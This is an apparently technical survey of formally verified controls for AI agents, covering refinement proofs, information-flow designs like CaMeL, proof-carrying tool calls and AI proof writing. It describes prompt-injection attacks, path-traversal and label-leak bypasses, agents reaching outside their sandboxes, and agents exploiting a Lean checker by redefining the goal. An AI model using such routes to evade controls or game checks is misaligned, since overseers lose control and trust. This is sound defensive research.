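### The soundness theorem

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a transition system. In state s, an action a produces an event e and a new state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if that step is acceptable and false otherwise. For the shop's approval rule, Π is false only if e is a payment over 200 euros and s contains no approval for it.

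The proof uses two such systems. The abstract system M is a short description of safe behaviour that people can read. The concrete system I follows the framework's real control loop, with its counters and records. They share the same actions but have their own policies, Π_M and Π_I. A relation R links abstract states to concrete ones, and a relation Q does the same for events. I refines M if three conditions hold:

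1. R links the two starting states.
2. Whenever R links the current states and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action, such that Q links the two events and R links the two new states.
3. For every such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

By the theorem, if M satisfies Π_M at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and I refines M, then I satisfies Π_I at every step, regardless of what chooses the actions.

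The proof is by induction along an arbitrary run of I. The first condition lets M start in a matching state, and the second lets M match each step of I in turn. This produces a run of M with the same actions, which satisfies Π_M because M is safe for all sequences of actions. Applying the third condition at each step then shows that the run of I is safe too.

### A permitted and a forbidden read

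Suppose the refund agent may read only files in the folder /shop/letters, and the model requests /shop/letters/0412.txt. The framework compares the path with the permitted folder, opens the file and adds the path to its record. M has a matching step, "read a file in the folder", and both policies hold.

Next the model requests /shop/payroll.txt. The comparison fails, so the framework opens nothing. M matches this with a "no effect" step, and the policies hold again because nothing was read. If a programmer had forgotten the comparison, a step in I would open the payroll file. M has no matching step, so the second condition would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

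The guarantee depends on how "in the folder" is defined. The lemma in Moon and Varshney's paper tests whether the text of the path starts with that of the permitted folder. The path /shop/letters/../payroll.txt passes this test, but ".." means "go up one folder", so it leads to the payroll file. Unless other code resolves paths first, the file would leak even though the proof is valid. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, causes the same problem.

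*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework from Amazon with a proof that the paths its file tools accept cannot climb out of the agent's folders. The software checks for symbolic links when it opens a file. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), a program can't refer to a file by a text path. It needs a value that represents a permitted folder, and the software follows any symbolic links before it narrows that value to a file.

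### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a 100-line framework in which developers describe an agent as a graph of steps. They verified its dispatch loop, the code that receives an action and decides what to run next, for an interface with four action types. The policy has three rules:

- The agent may read only files under the workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on an allowlist.
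- It may take no more than a set number of steps.

An AI pipeline wrote the specification and proof, and Dafny checked each path through the loop in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny then compiled the verified source into Python. When the researchers gave the compiled program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

The trusted base still includes the policy, the relations R and Q, Dafny itself and a small piece of code that converts the model's text into a typed action. The model of the framework also omits concurrency, timing and hardware faults.

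Other projects connect the proof to the running code in different ways. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate written in Rust, with proofs about an abstract model that mirrors the code line by line. Formal checking found two defects that testing had missed, including one in which the gate recorded an action as rejected after releasing it. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reports no disagreements between a formal model and the running system on more than 70,000 random inputs. That suggests a disagreement rate below about 1 in 23,000 for similar inputs, but an attacker would not choose inputs at random. L3M avoids a separate model because its developers wrote both the framework and the proofs in Lean.

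### Model capability and interface width

The PocketFlow proof, unlike a proof about a neural network, still holds after the model is retrained, because it covers every action that any model could request through the interface. This includes more capable models, which can choose better among those actions but cannot add new ones.

The proof grows with the interface because every action type needs its own case, in which the verifier must show that every rule still holds. Four action types and three rules give 12 combinations. Forty types and 30 rules would give 1,200, although most would be trivial. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried an interface with dozens of action types. L3M is closer to that size, with 25 principal kinds of effect, from reading files to starting other agents. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of its individual checks but only argue informally that the checks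 combine into a safe whole.

A general *shell* action, which runs any command the model writes, makes the guarantee meaningless. The proof is easier because it covers one action with one text argument, but the event "the framework ran a command" doesn't record what the command did. If a command prints the payroll file, no ReadFile event occurs, so the rule about reading files is formally satisfied even though the command read one. The tool allowlist has a similar weakness. The proof shows that a tool's name is on the list, which does little to limit the agent if the tool can run arbitrary code.

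Developers sometimes try to recover control by inspecting the text of each command. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug from March 2026 that made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, check only the first part of a compound command against its list of forbidden commands. Even a correct check can miss a short program that opens a forbidden file itself. L3M's sandboxed shell has no network access, and each command goes to a reviewer by default. L3M also has an unsandboxed shell, which its developers exclude from their safety argument.

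Zhou and colleagues' system, Elba, keeps some of the shell's flexibility by letting the agent write programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies which effects it may have. The agent can sort, filter and calculate freely, but the type checker rejects any program with an effect the developer has not allowed. Any helper agents the program starts are under the same or stricter restrictions.

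### Separating instructions from data

A typed boundary can check an action's arguments without tracking where they came from. Suppose a letter to the shop contains the hidden instruction "send the refund to this account instead". If SendPayment also takes an account number, a payment of 150 euros to the attacker's account breaks no rule about amounts or approvals. *Information-flow control* addresses this by recording the origin of each value and restricting where that value may go.

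The best-known design of this kind for agents is Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025). As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it has three main parts:

- A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program. It never reads untrusted data.
- A *quarantined* model reads letters, web pages and other untrusted text and extracts values from them. It has no tools.
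- An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, it checks the labels against a policy.

In the shop, the plan might be to read the letter, have the quarantined model extract the order number and account, look up the order, and pay. Instructions in the letter can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the letter. They can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. The policy has to block payment to that account, for example by requiring account numbers to come from the shop's own records.

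Untrusted data can also affect which branch of a plan the interpreter follows. This matters when an agent must plan for many situations in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), for example, adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes all the loops and branches before the agent looks at the screen, and a misleading screen could then steer the agent into the wrong branch.

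Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their program converts the plan into a finite-state machine, and a model checker searches it for forbidden sequences, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If the checker finds one, the privileged model receives the counterexample and tries to repair the plan. The check allows for any number of passes through each loop, so it may reject some safe plans.

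Labels are easy to get wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how a plan could leak a secret bank balance past CaMeL's checks. The plan sets two public variables, "rich" and "temp", to true. If the balance is above a threshold, it sets "temp" to false. If "temp" is still true, it sets "rich" to false. As a result, "rich" ends up true exactly when the balance is above the threshold. But in that case the plan never executes the line that sets "rich" to false, so CaMeL still labels the variable public and allows an email that depends on it.

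Garby and colleagues built a small programming language to rule out such leaks. They prove *noninterference*, which means that changing a secret doesn't change the probability of any result an outsider can see, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A similar guarantee limits the influence of untrusted data. They checked the proof in Lean, and it applies to the same interpreter that calls the language model. A program can override the protection only by explicitly *endorsing* a value, which marks untrusted data as trusted.

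### What flow control costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking or sending Slack messages while attackers plant instructions in the data. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with and without its policies. *SPA* (2026) reports the same comparison for another system that plans before it reads. Zhou and colleagues tested Elba with four recent models, but made the helper agents that read untrusted data obey any instructions they found there.

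| System and test | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | 66.7% | 37.5% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| *SPA*, plans with concrete tools | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Elba, Slack, forced obedience (Zhou and colleagues) | 67–76% | 40–48% | 16–42% | 0% |

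The task figures for Elba come from runs under attack, and the figures for the other two come from runs without attacks. In all three cases, the checks stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from completing between a quarter and a half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Many ordinary requests, such as paying a bill that arrived by email, require untrusted data to affect a sensitive action.

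The first two rows are weak evidence about security, because almost no attack succeeded even without the checks. *APPA* (2026) omits AgentDojo partly for this reason. Leading models have learned to resist its standard attacks, although *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested. Forcing the model to obey, as in the third row, is a better test of a boundary that is supposed to work whatever the model does. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar method, which inserts the malicious tool call directly.

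The loss of useful work can be avoided. An agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in their own language completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and its checks on, partly by endorsing some data in advance. Across three models, this endorsement allowed two of 1,296 attacks to succeed, both in a task that told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment the file specified. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked these attacks but could not have done the task. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that flow policies raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7 per cent while reducing successful attacks, though for one strong model they blocked some safe actions.

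A design can also achieve a low attack rate by preventing the agent from doing much of its work. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a filter that withholds tools from the agent stopped all attacks on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 25.0 per cent of its tasks, compared with 86.6 per cent undefended. A gate that checked each action let 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 79.7 per cent. The gate still had a gap, because it looked for a message's destination in fields with names like "recipient", while the benchmark's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". A proof about the gate's logic would not have found this mistake, because it was in the description of the interface.

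### When protected agents call each other

CaMeL's protection is not compositional. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

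The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted and followed their plans. But the coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted user request and planned the extra email. In contract terms, each agent assumes that its instructions contain only trusted text, but the agent calling it has no obligation to guarantee this.

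Peters-Gill and colleagues close the gap by giving every message two channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output. All other data arrives in labelled variables that this model can't read. To show that the plan for the whole system then depends only on trusted text, they start with the first agent's plan and replace each call to another agent with that agent's plan.

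In tests with five models, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9 per cent without protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately and zero with the two channels. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and adding the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered task success by 13.4 points and the second channel by another 0.85. The system builds on CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the labelling error that Garby and colleagues found.

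### Testing effect exclusivity

The theorem about boundary events applies to the real world only under *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that an agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. If the refund agent can also run Python code on a computer that stores the bank password, it can pay customers without requesting a SendPayment action. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) also distinguishes what Lean has checked from what must be true of the deployed system for the result to apply.

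The assumption of effect exclusivity is hard to satisfy. METR, an evaluator, and Anthropic reported incidents in August and October 2026, respectively, in which supposedly isolated agents reached outside systems. Engineers can test for such gaps by acting as a hijacked model would and trying every route they can think of, including network connections, stored passwords, shared folders and the code that parses the model's output. A single working route disproves effect exclusivity, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, because there may be a route nobody tried.

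Eisenach and colleagues point out that compiling a program can run code, because build scripts and compiler plugins execute during the build. An agent allowed to edit and compile files can therefore do more than those two actions suggest. They also note that no technical control covers the text a model writes to a person. If an employee pastes a command from the agent's reply into a terminal, the command never passes through the agent's interface.

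Designers can make the assumption of effect exclusivity more plausible by keeping all credentials in the component that carries out approved actions, as Rhodes and Kang do with their effector. Moon and Varshney also recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the whole process. Sandboxes have flaws too, and their paper cites one in the Linux kernel that had existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in 2026. A more capable model is more likely to find such a flaw, so effect exclusivity may weaken as models improve, although the proof itself does not.

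### Harm through permitted actions

Even with perfect effect exclusivity, the method covers only rules about actions, their arguments, events and the framework's state. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation because these depend on what the model's words mean. The policy would therefore allow a refund even if the agent's message misled a manager into approving it.

Permitted actions can also do harm directly. An agent with permission to delete old orders can delete the wrong ones, and one that can both read private files and send email can leak data. Limiting what crosses an interface reduces this danger but does not remove it. In one arrangement that Eisenach and colleagues describe, an agent with no access to the project's files or the network reads a suspicious bug report and answers a single question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". A second agent receives the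 answer but never reads the report, so hidden instructions can influence it only through the choice of answer. The wrong answer could still lead it to ignore a serious bug.

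## Requiring a proof before each action

The PocketFlow proof covers every action an agent could request, but only because someone wrote a policy separating permitted actions from forbidden ones before the agent started. Another approach lets the agent request any action but requires it to attach a proof that the action follows the agreed rules in the current situation. Software checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

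### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems research in the 1990s. Applications wanted to run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to pick out the network packets they needed. A faulty program there could damage the whole machine, so kernels ran these packet filters through a slow interpreter that checked every memory access. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, let applications supply fast machine code instead, together with a proof that the code was safe. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the general procedure:

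1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which defines what foreign code may do.
2. The producer computes a formula from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
4. The recipient computes the formula again from the code it received, checks that the proof establishes it, and then runs the code as often as it likes.

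The recipient doesn't have to trust the producer. If an attacker alters the code, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer fits. If altered code still passes the check, it is safe too.

In Necula's tests, the proved filters ran ten times faster than interpreted ones. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the kernel had to do it only once. Necula and Lee say the main practical difficulty is finding the proofs.

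This method moves the difficult work of finding proofs out of the trusted base, so only the checker and the policy have to be right. Finding a proof can take long searches, clever heuristics and human help, and a program that does this is large and likely to contain bugs. But a bug can only stop the program from finding a proof or make it produce an invalid one, which the checker rejects.

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) reduced this trusted part to under 2,700 lines of code, compared with 36,000 in an earlier proof-carrying system. The specification made up 1,865 of those lines, and more than half of it described what the processor's instructions do. Appel and colleagues point out that an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem.

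### An agreement that software enforces

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same division of labour to an agent's tool calls. The parties write an agreement in a formal language, and a program called the Airlock blocks every call without a valid proof of compliance. The paper calls this agreement a "contract", but *enforced agreement* is less confusing here because the agreement, unlike a component contract, binds people and the agents that work for them.

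In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. Their agreement has five main parts:

- The *clauses* must hold at every instant. Spending commitments, including fees, stay within 2,000 euros. Only the consulate receives the passport. Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
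- The *tools* let the agent rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim payment. Each has a *tool model*, a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds if state s′ may occur during a call with input i that starts in state s. The model has to include intermediate states, errors and relevant outside changes, such as a hotel cancelling a room.
- The *view* is the part of the state that the agent can see, here everything except the passport's contents.
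- The *goal* is a confirmed room for each night and a granted visa. Proving it releases 300 euros that the Airlock holds for the agency.
- The *control step* is a routine that the Airlock runs by itself between the agent's calls. It refunds the 300 euros if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

A rating requires judgement, so the parties appoint an *expert*, in this case a specific AI model with a specific prompt. The Airlock records the expert's rating, and a repeated request about the same evidence returns the same rating.

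### The obligation for one call

Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies all the clauses. When the agent has seen view v and requests a tool with input i, the Airlock writes down the statement that the agent must prove, called the *obligation*:

For every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s):

- at least one state s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and
- every state s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C(s′).

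A state is active if the agreement has started and not yet ended. The proof must cover every compliant state that the agent can't distinguish from the current one, so that hidden facts can't turn an approved call into a violation. For instance, if the agent couldn't see how much it had spent, the proof would have to cover the case where it had spent all 2,000 euros, and the agent could never justify a paid booking.

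The first condition prevents the Airlock from approving a call that the model does not cover. If the model allows no outcome for a call, the second condition holds trivially and would not block the call on its own.

In the paper's session, the agent first tries to book one night at the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for at most 260 euros. Suppose the booking tool's model allows the state either to stay as it is or to gain the booking and its maximum cost. The agent then has to prove

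0 + 260 ≤ 2,000 and rating(Belvedere) ≥ 7.

The first part is true, but the expert has not rated the hotel, so the obligation is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5.

It then tries the Aurora, which the expert rates at 8. For one night there at 900 euros, it has to prove

0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7.

Both parts are true, and the booking doesn't send the passport to anyone, so all the clauses still hold. A short Lean script proves this, and the Airlock makes the booking. If the agent then booked a second night for 500 euros, a third night at 700 would fail, because 1,400 + 700 is more than 2,000.

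Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to an outside address. The Airlock rejects that call too, because the address is not an approved recipient. The Airlock cannot detect commissions or hidden instructions, but it doesn't need to, because a call that would break a clause has a false obligation regardless of why the agent makes it.

### Waiting for a proof, and getting paid

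Preparing a proof takes time, and the situation may change meanwhile. Each request therefore specifies the view it relies on and the maximum number of control steps, n, that may pass before the call runs. The proof must cover every state the control model allows within n steps. A larger n leaves more time to find the proof but makes the statement harder to prove. An accepted proof authorises one call. A request lapses if the agent makes another call after the view that the request relies on.

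The control step must also preserve the clauses. One proof, which the Airlock checks before the agreement starts, covers every later control step. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs cloud-computing jobs on a budget B. If b is the bill so far, r the highest rate at which it can grow and h the time needed to shut everything down, one clause is

b + r × h ≤ B.

With a budget of 100 euros, a rate of 2 euros a minute and a shutdown time of 3 minutes, shutdown must begin by the time the bill reaches 94 euros. If the control step waits a minute at a time, it may wait again only if the bill is at most 92 euros. This limit resembles the recoverable set in the Simplex architecture, since the Airlock always keeps enough of the budget in reserve to stop safely.

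To claim its payment, the travel agent must prove that the goal has been met, so a claim fails while the visa is still pending. Once the rooms are booked and the visa is granted, the agent can prove the goal, and the Airlock starts the payment without asking the family. The family therefore can't refuse to pay for finished work.

### Why not write a permission policy?

Many safeguards for agents apply fixed rules, which can be very fast. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a gate that checks lists of forbidden commands, paths and domains in under a millisecond. But whoever writes a permission policy must work out in advance which calls are safe. To keep the trip within budget, they might cap each night at 600 euros, so that three nights cost at most 1,800. That rule would also reject a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 is within budget.

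Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the obligation is the most permissive safe rule. For given tool models and a given view, any rule that allows only calls certain to preserve the clauses also rejects every call whose obligation is false. A policy engine could apply this rule only if a program could always decide whether the obligation is true, and for some clauses no such program exists. The Airlock can still enforce those clauses because it only has to check a proof that the obligation is true for a particular call.

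The travel agreement does not need this generality. A few lines of code that compare the total with 2,000 and the rating with 7 would allow the same bookings without any proofs. Proofs are more useful when the safety of a call depends on a longer argument, such as one about several pending payments in different currencies and a refund that may not arrive. With proofs, the parties also don't have to derive a separate rule for each tool, as long as the agent can find the proofs.

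### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem covers every agent, including malicious ones, and every sequence of requests and proofs. If seven assumptions hold, the safety conditions the parties defined remain true in the world at every instant from the start of the agreement until it closes.

The proof is by induction over the operations that the Airlock carries out. The agreement starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. Each control step keeps them satisfied because of the proof checked at the start, and each call does so because the agent has proved its obligation. The Airlock runs one operation at a time, so each begins in the state where the last one ended. The remaining assumptions extend the result from the recorded state to the world.

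Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record who is responsible for each assumption. The assignments can differ between agreements, so the last column lists the most likely candidates.

| Assumption | In plain words | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | The checker's developers |
| A2, coverage | The tool models include every state that can occur during an operation | The tools' developers and the services they use |
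| A3, initialisation and control | The control step starts the agreement in a compliant state and keeps it compliant | The agreement's author, by supplying a proof |
| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock follows its design and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | The Airlock's provider |
| A5, fidelity | The recorded state always describes the world correctly | The tools' developers and outside services, such as the payment provider |
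| A6, adequacy | The clauses and the goal imply what the parties want in the world | The parties |
| A7, isolation | The agent can affect the protected system only through the Airlock | The Airlock's provider |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be competent or honest, so the parties can replace the agent without redoing the argument. They can also verify which software the Airlock is running before they sign. A7 is a form of effect exclusivity and is as hard to establish here as for a verified framework. If the agent could pay merchants directly, either the records would stop matching the world or the tool models would have to include those payments. In the second case, the agent might not be able to prove that any call is safe.

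A1 looks like the safest assumption, because people have studied small checkers for decades. The Airlock can add protection by requiring several independent checkers to accept the same proof, so that only one of them needs to be sound. A presentation by Lean's developers (2026) lists independent versions of Lean's *kernel*, the part that checks proofs, and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs.

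But the checker must also receive the right statement. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agent that writes its own statement could redefine a symbol so that the obligation just means "true", and they cite a case where agents exploited a Lean submission system this way. The Airlock therefore builds each obligation from the agreed definitions. SafeVerify, a checking tool for Lean, addresses the same problem by comparing submitted proofs with the required statements and guarding against added axioms.

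Such precautions enlarge the trusted base. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes agents that write proofs in Rocq, another proof language. Its auditing procedure relies on the Rocq kernel, the compiler, the permitted proof commands, the libraries, a plugin and a script. Even if the kernel is sound, a bug in any of the others might let an invalid proof through.

### From the ledger to the bank account

Coverage means that the recorded state changes only in ways the models allow. It does not guarantee fidelity, which means that the records match the world. For example, an agent could keep its recorded spending below 2,000 euros while a hotel charged unrecorded fees.

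The paper shows how to rule this out for payments. The Airlock keeps a ledger of payment instructions, each with a spending limit. For instruction j, let r_j be the limit in the ledger, u_j the limit that the payment provider has issued and a_j the amount charged so far. The ledger describes the world correctly if, for every j,

a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j.

Summing over all the instructions shows that total charges do not exceed the ledger total, which the budget clause caps at 2,000 euros.

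Two conditions keep these inequalities true. First, the Airlock writes each entry before it sends the instruction, never removes or lowers an entry, and nothing else can issue instructions. If it waited for a receipt before writing the entry, a merchant could charge the account before the ledger had an entry for the charge. Second, the provider never charges more than the limit, fees included.

Engineers can prove that their code writes the entry first, but they depend on the provider to meet the second condition. If the provider lets charges exceed a limit by 5 per cent, an instruction for 900 euros needs a ledger entry of 945 euros. The protection can continue after the agreement ends if nobody issues new instructions and the provider still respects the old limits, because the ledger already allows for charges that arrive late.

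### Capability modules

Many agreements involve payments, so it would be wasteful to repeat this argument for each one. Ciliberto and colleagues package it in a *capability module*, which consists of

(W, Σ, ρ, T, idle).

W describes the relevant part of the world, such as the payment provider's records. Σ is the set of recorded states, such as possible ledgers. The relation ρ defines when a recorded state describes the world correctly. T is the set of tools with their models, including *idle*, which describes what may change while no other tool in the module is running. For example, while the payment module is idle, its ledger stays the same, but merchants may still charge against earlier instructions.

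Developers prove coverage and fidelity once for each module. To build a travel agent, they can then combine a payment module with a booking module that records the hotel service's replies. The *product* of the two contains both sets of records, and each tool runs alongside the other module's idle tool. A payment thus becomes

pay ⊗ idle_book,

where ⊗ means that both run during the same operation.

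The separate proofs carry over to the product provided that the payment module already allows everything that happens to payments during the combined operation, and the booking module does the same for bookings. This condition holds if a merchant charges an earlier instruction while a booking is in progress, because the payment module's idle tool allows for such charges. It fails if the booking service can charge the account directly, since that charge would have no ledger entry. Separate records do not prevent one module from affecting the other's part of the world, so in that case the developers would have to change the modules or analyse them together.

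An *extension* adds records or tools that connect existing modules. The travel application might add a register linking each order to its booking confirmation and payment. The existing tools never write to this register, but they can still make its entries false. For example, a cancellation makes an entry false if it means "the hotel is still holding this room", but not if it means "the service issued this confirmation". Developers must therefore check every existing tool, including idle, against the meaning of the new register.

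| Claim in the travel agreement | Proof |
|---|---|
| The ledger contains every payment instruction before the provider receives it | Reused from the payment module |
| Every recorded confirmation came from the booking service | Reused from the booking module |
| Neither module causes effects that the other does not allow | New for this combination |
| The purchase register stays correct | New for this extension |
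| The control step keeps to this budget and deadline | New for this agreement |
| The clauses protect what the family wants to protect | New for this agreement |

Reused proofs are valid only while the conditions they depend on hold. If the payment provider changes who may issue instructions, its customers have to review every agreement that relies on the old rule.

Some requirements also span several modules. For example, a budget shared by two payment providers needs a clause stating that the combined total in their ledgers never exceeds it. The method assumes that each module has its own records, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave modules that share a resource to other techniques.

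### What finding the proofs might cost

Ciliberto and colleagues have written a version of the theory in Lean 4 and published the definitions and machine-checked proofs with their code. The proofs establish what follows from the theory's assumptions but don't test whether those assumptions hold.

The paper does not report how often agents find the proofs they need, how long the search takes or how many useful actions the Airlock blocks for lack of a proof. It proposes measuring these in future, along with completed tasks, so that a system can't count as successful by rejecting everything.

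The nearest figures come from software repair. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether agents can fix real programs and prove the fixes correct. Agents that received a specification called the verifier about 3.3 times, and agents that had to write one called it between 2.7 and 4.2 times. With one verifier, Nagini, they needed about 2.6 calls for each successful check. A few attempts per booking would hardly matter to an agent booking travel, but a share-trading agent's request might expire in that time. These figures are at best a rough guide, because proofs about code fixes may be much harder than proofs about bookings, many of which need only arithmetic.

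Modules could reduce the work by supplying ready-made lemmas, such as an upper bound on the cost of a payment. The agent can also pass the task to a separate AI prover, because the Airlock's decision does not depend on which system found the proof.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

If a tool model omits a possible outcome, a valid proof can authorise a harmful call. Authentication doesn't solve this problem. It can establish that a confirmation came from the booking service, but the hotel may still give the family's room to someone else, and no proof inside the Airlock can prevent that.

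Badly written clauses are just as dangerous. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agreement that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The formal goal in their own travel example has a similar gap. It requires a booking for each of the three nights, but hotels in three different towns would satisfy it. The paper suggests using AI agents to search for such outcomes so that the parties can add the missing conditions before they sign.

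Appointing an expert to judge a vague requirement makes the requirement enforceable, but the expert can still be wrong. For example, if the expert is an AI model that rates hotels, a hotel could write its description to impress the model. Recording the first verdict stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets one it prefers, but it also preserves a mistaken verdict. The parties can test the expert on borderline and misleading cases beforehand and specify what new evidence would justify another rating.

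The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job. The Airlock can still enforce a deadline, because "the agreement is no longer running after day 30" is a safety property. It can guarantee that it starts either the payment or the refund by then, but not that the bank completes the transfer.

Finally, the theory covers one agent under one agreement. If the family signed separate agreements with two agencies, each with a budget of 2,000 euros, both agents could comply while spending 4,000 in total. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources, and agents that subcontract work, to a second paper. They also note that an agreement can serve its parties at the expense of others. The Airlock would enforce a price-fixing deal between two sellers as reliably as it enforces the family's budget.

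## Using AI to write models, specifications and proofs

An agent that must attach a proof to every action is useful only if proofs are easy to produce. For most of the history of verification, they took a great deal of work, which held back every compositional method. Dividing a system into parts reduced the computation needed, but people still had to write most of the contracts and proofs by hand.

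### What proofs used to cost

The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose C code researchers proved correct against a specification. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and research into new tools, and that a second attempt would take less than 10. The kernel has roughly 8,700 lines of code, so the team completed about 350 lines per person-year. At that rate, a system of ten million lines would take nearly 30,000 person-years.

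Most of the cost of verifying seL4 was labour. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by one of seL4's developers, reports over 20 lines of proof per line of C, almost all written by hand. The verification was still cheaper than conventional certification, which would have given less assurance and, by an industry rule of thumb, cost $8.7 million. Verification therefore made sense for a small, rarely changed program that many systems share, but not for an agent framework that its developers rewrite every month.

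### What AI provers can do now

In early 2026, AI was much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. In February, Lean's creator, de Moura, described a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents had written in two weeks for under $20,000 (*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, 2026). He wrote that AI could not yet prove it correct. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4. Both models recognised the project but misused one of its standard proof commands.

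Models did better on small programs. DafnyBench tests whether a model can add the hints that Dafny needs to verify each of 782 programs. The best model solved 68 per cent when the benchmark came out. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model later solved about 89 per cent, and about 96 per cent of the programs were solved by at least one of the models tested. Writing both a program and its proof in Lean was harder. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the success rate on the largest benchmark for that task was 27 per cent when it was released.

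The clearest sign of change comes from VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competition problems in the programming language Rust, published in May 2026. Each comes with an expert-reviewed specification. The best model at the time, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct program for 92 per cent of the problems and a correct specification for 48 per cent. Given the program and the specification, it found a proof at the first attempt for only 14 per cent. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof.

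The two figures are not directly comparable because GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem, whereas Opus could submit up to 40 versions and read the error messages in between. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave Opus the original task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts, so most of its success on these problems came from feedback, which a proof checker can supply without limit. Opus may have seen the published answers to this version of the task, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these problems before.

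In one problem, a program reverses the digits of a number in a loop. The proof needs an invariant, and Opus found a suitable one, which says that at every step, continuing from the current state leads to the expected answer. Opus needed about two minutes and three submissions. People used to spend much of their time looking for such invariants, as Dardik and Kang did for the MongoDB protocol.

### The largest proofs

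In March, *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reported that ten agents had built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. By September, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) described a 1.6-million-line Rocq proof that agents had written about xv6, a small operating system used in teaching.

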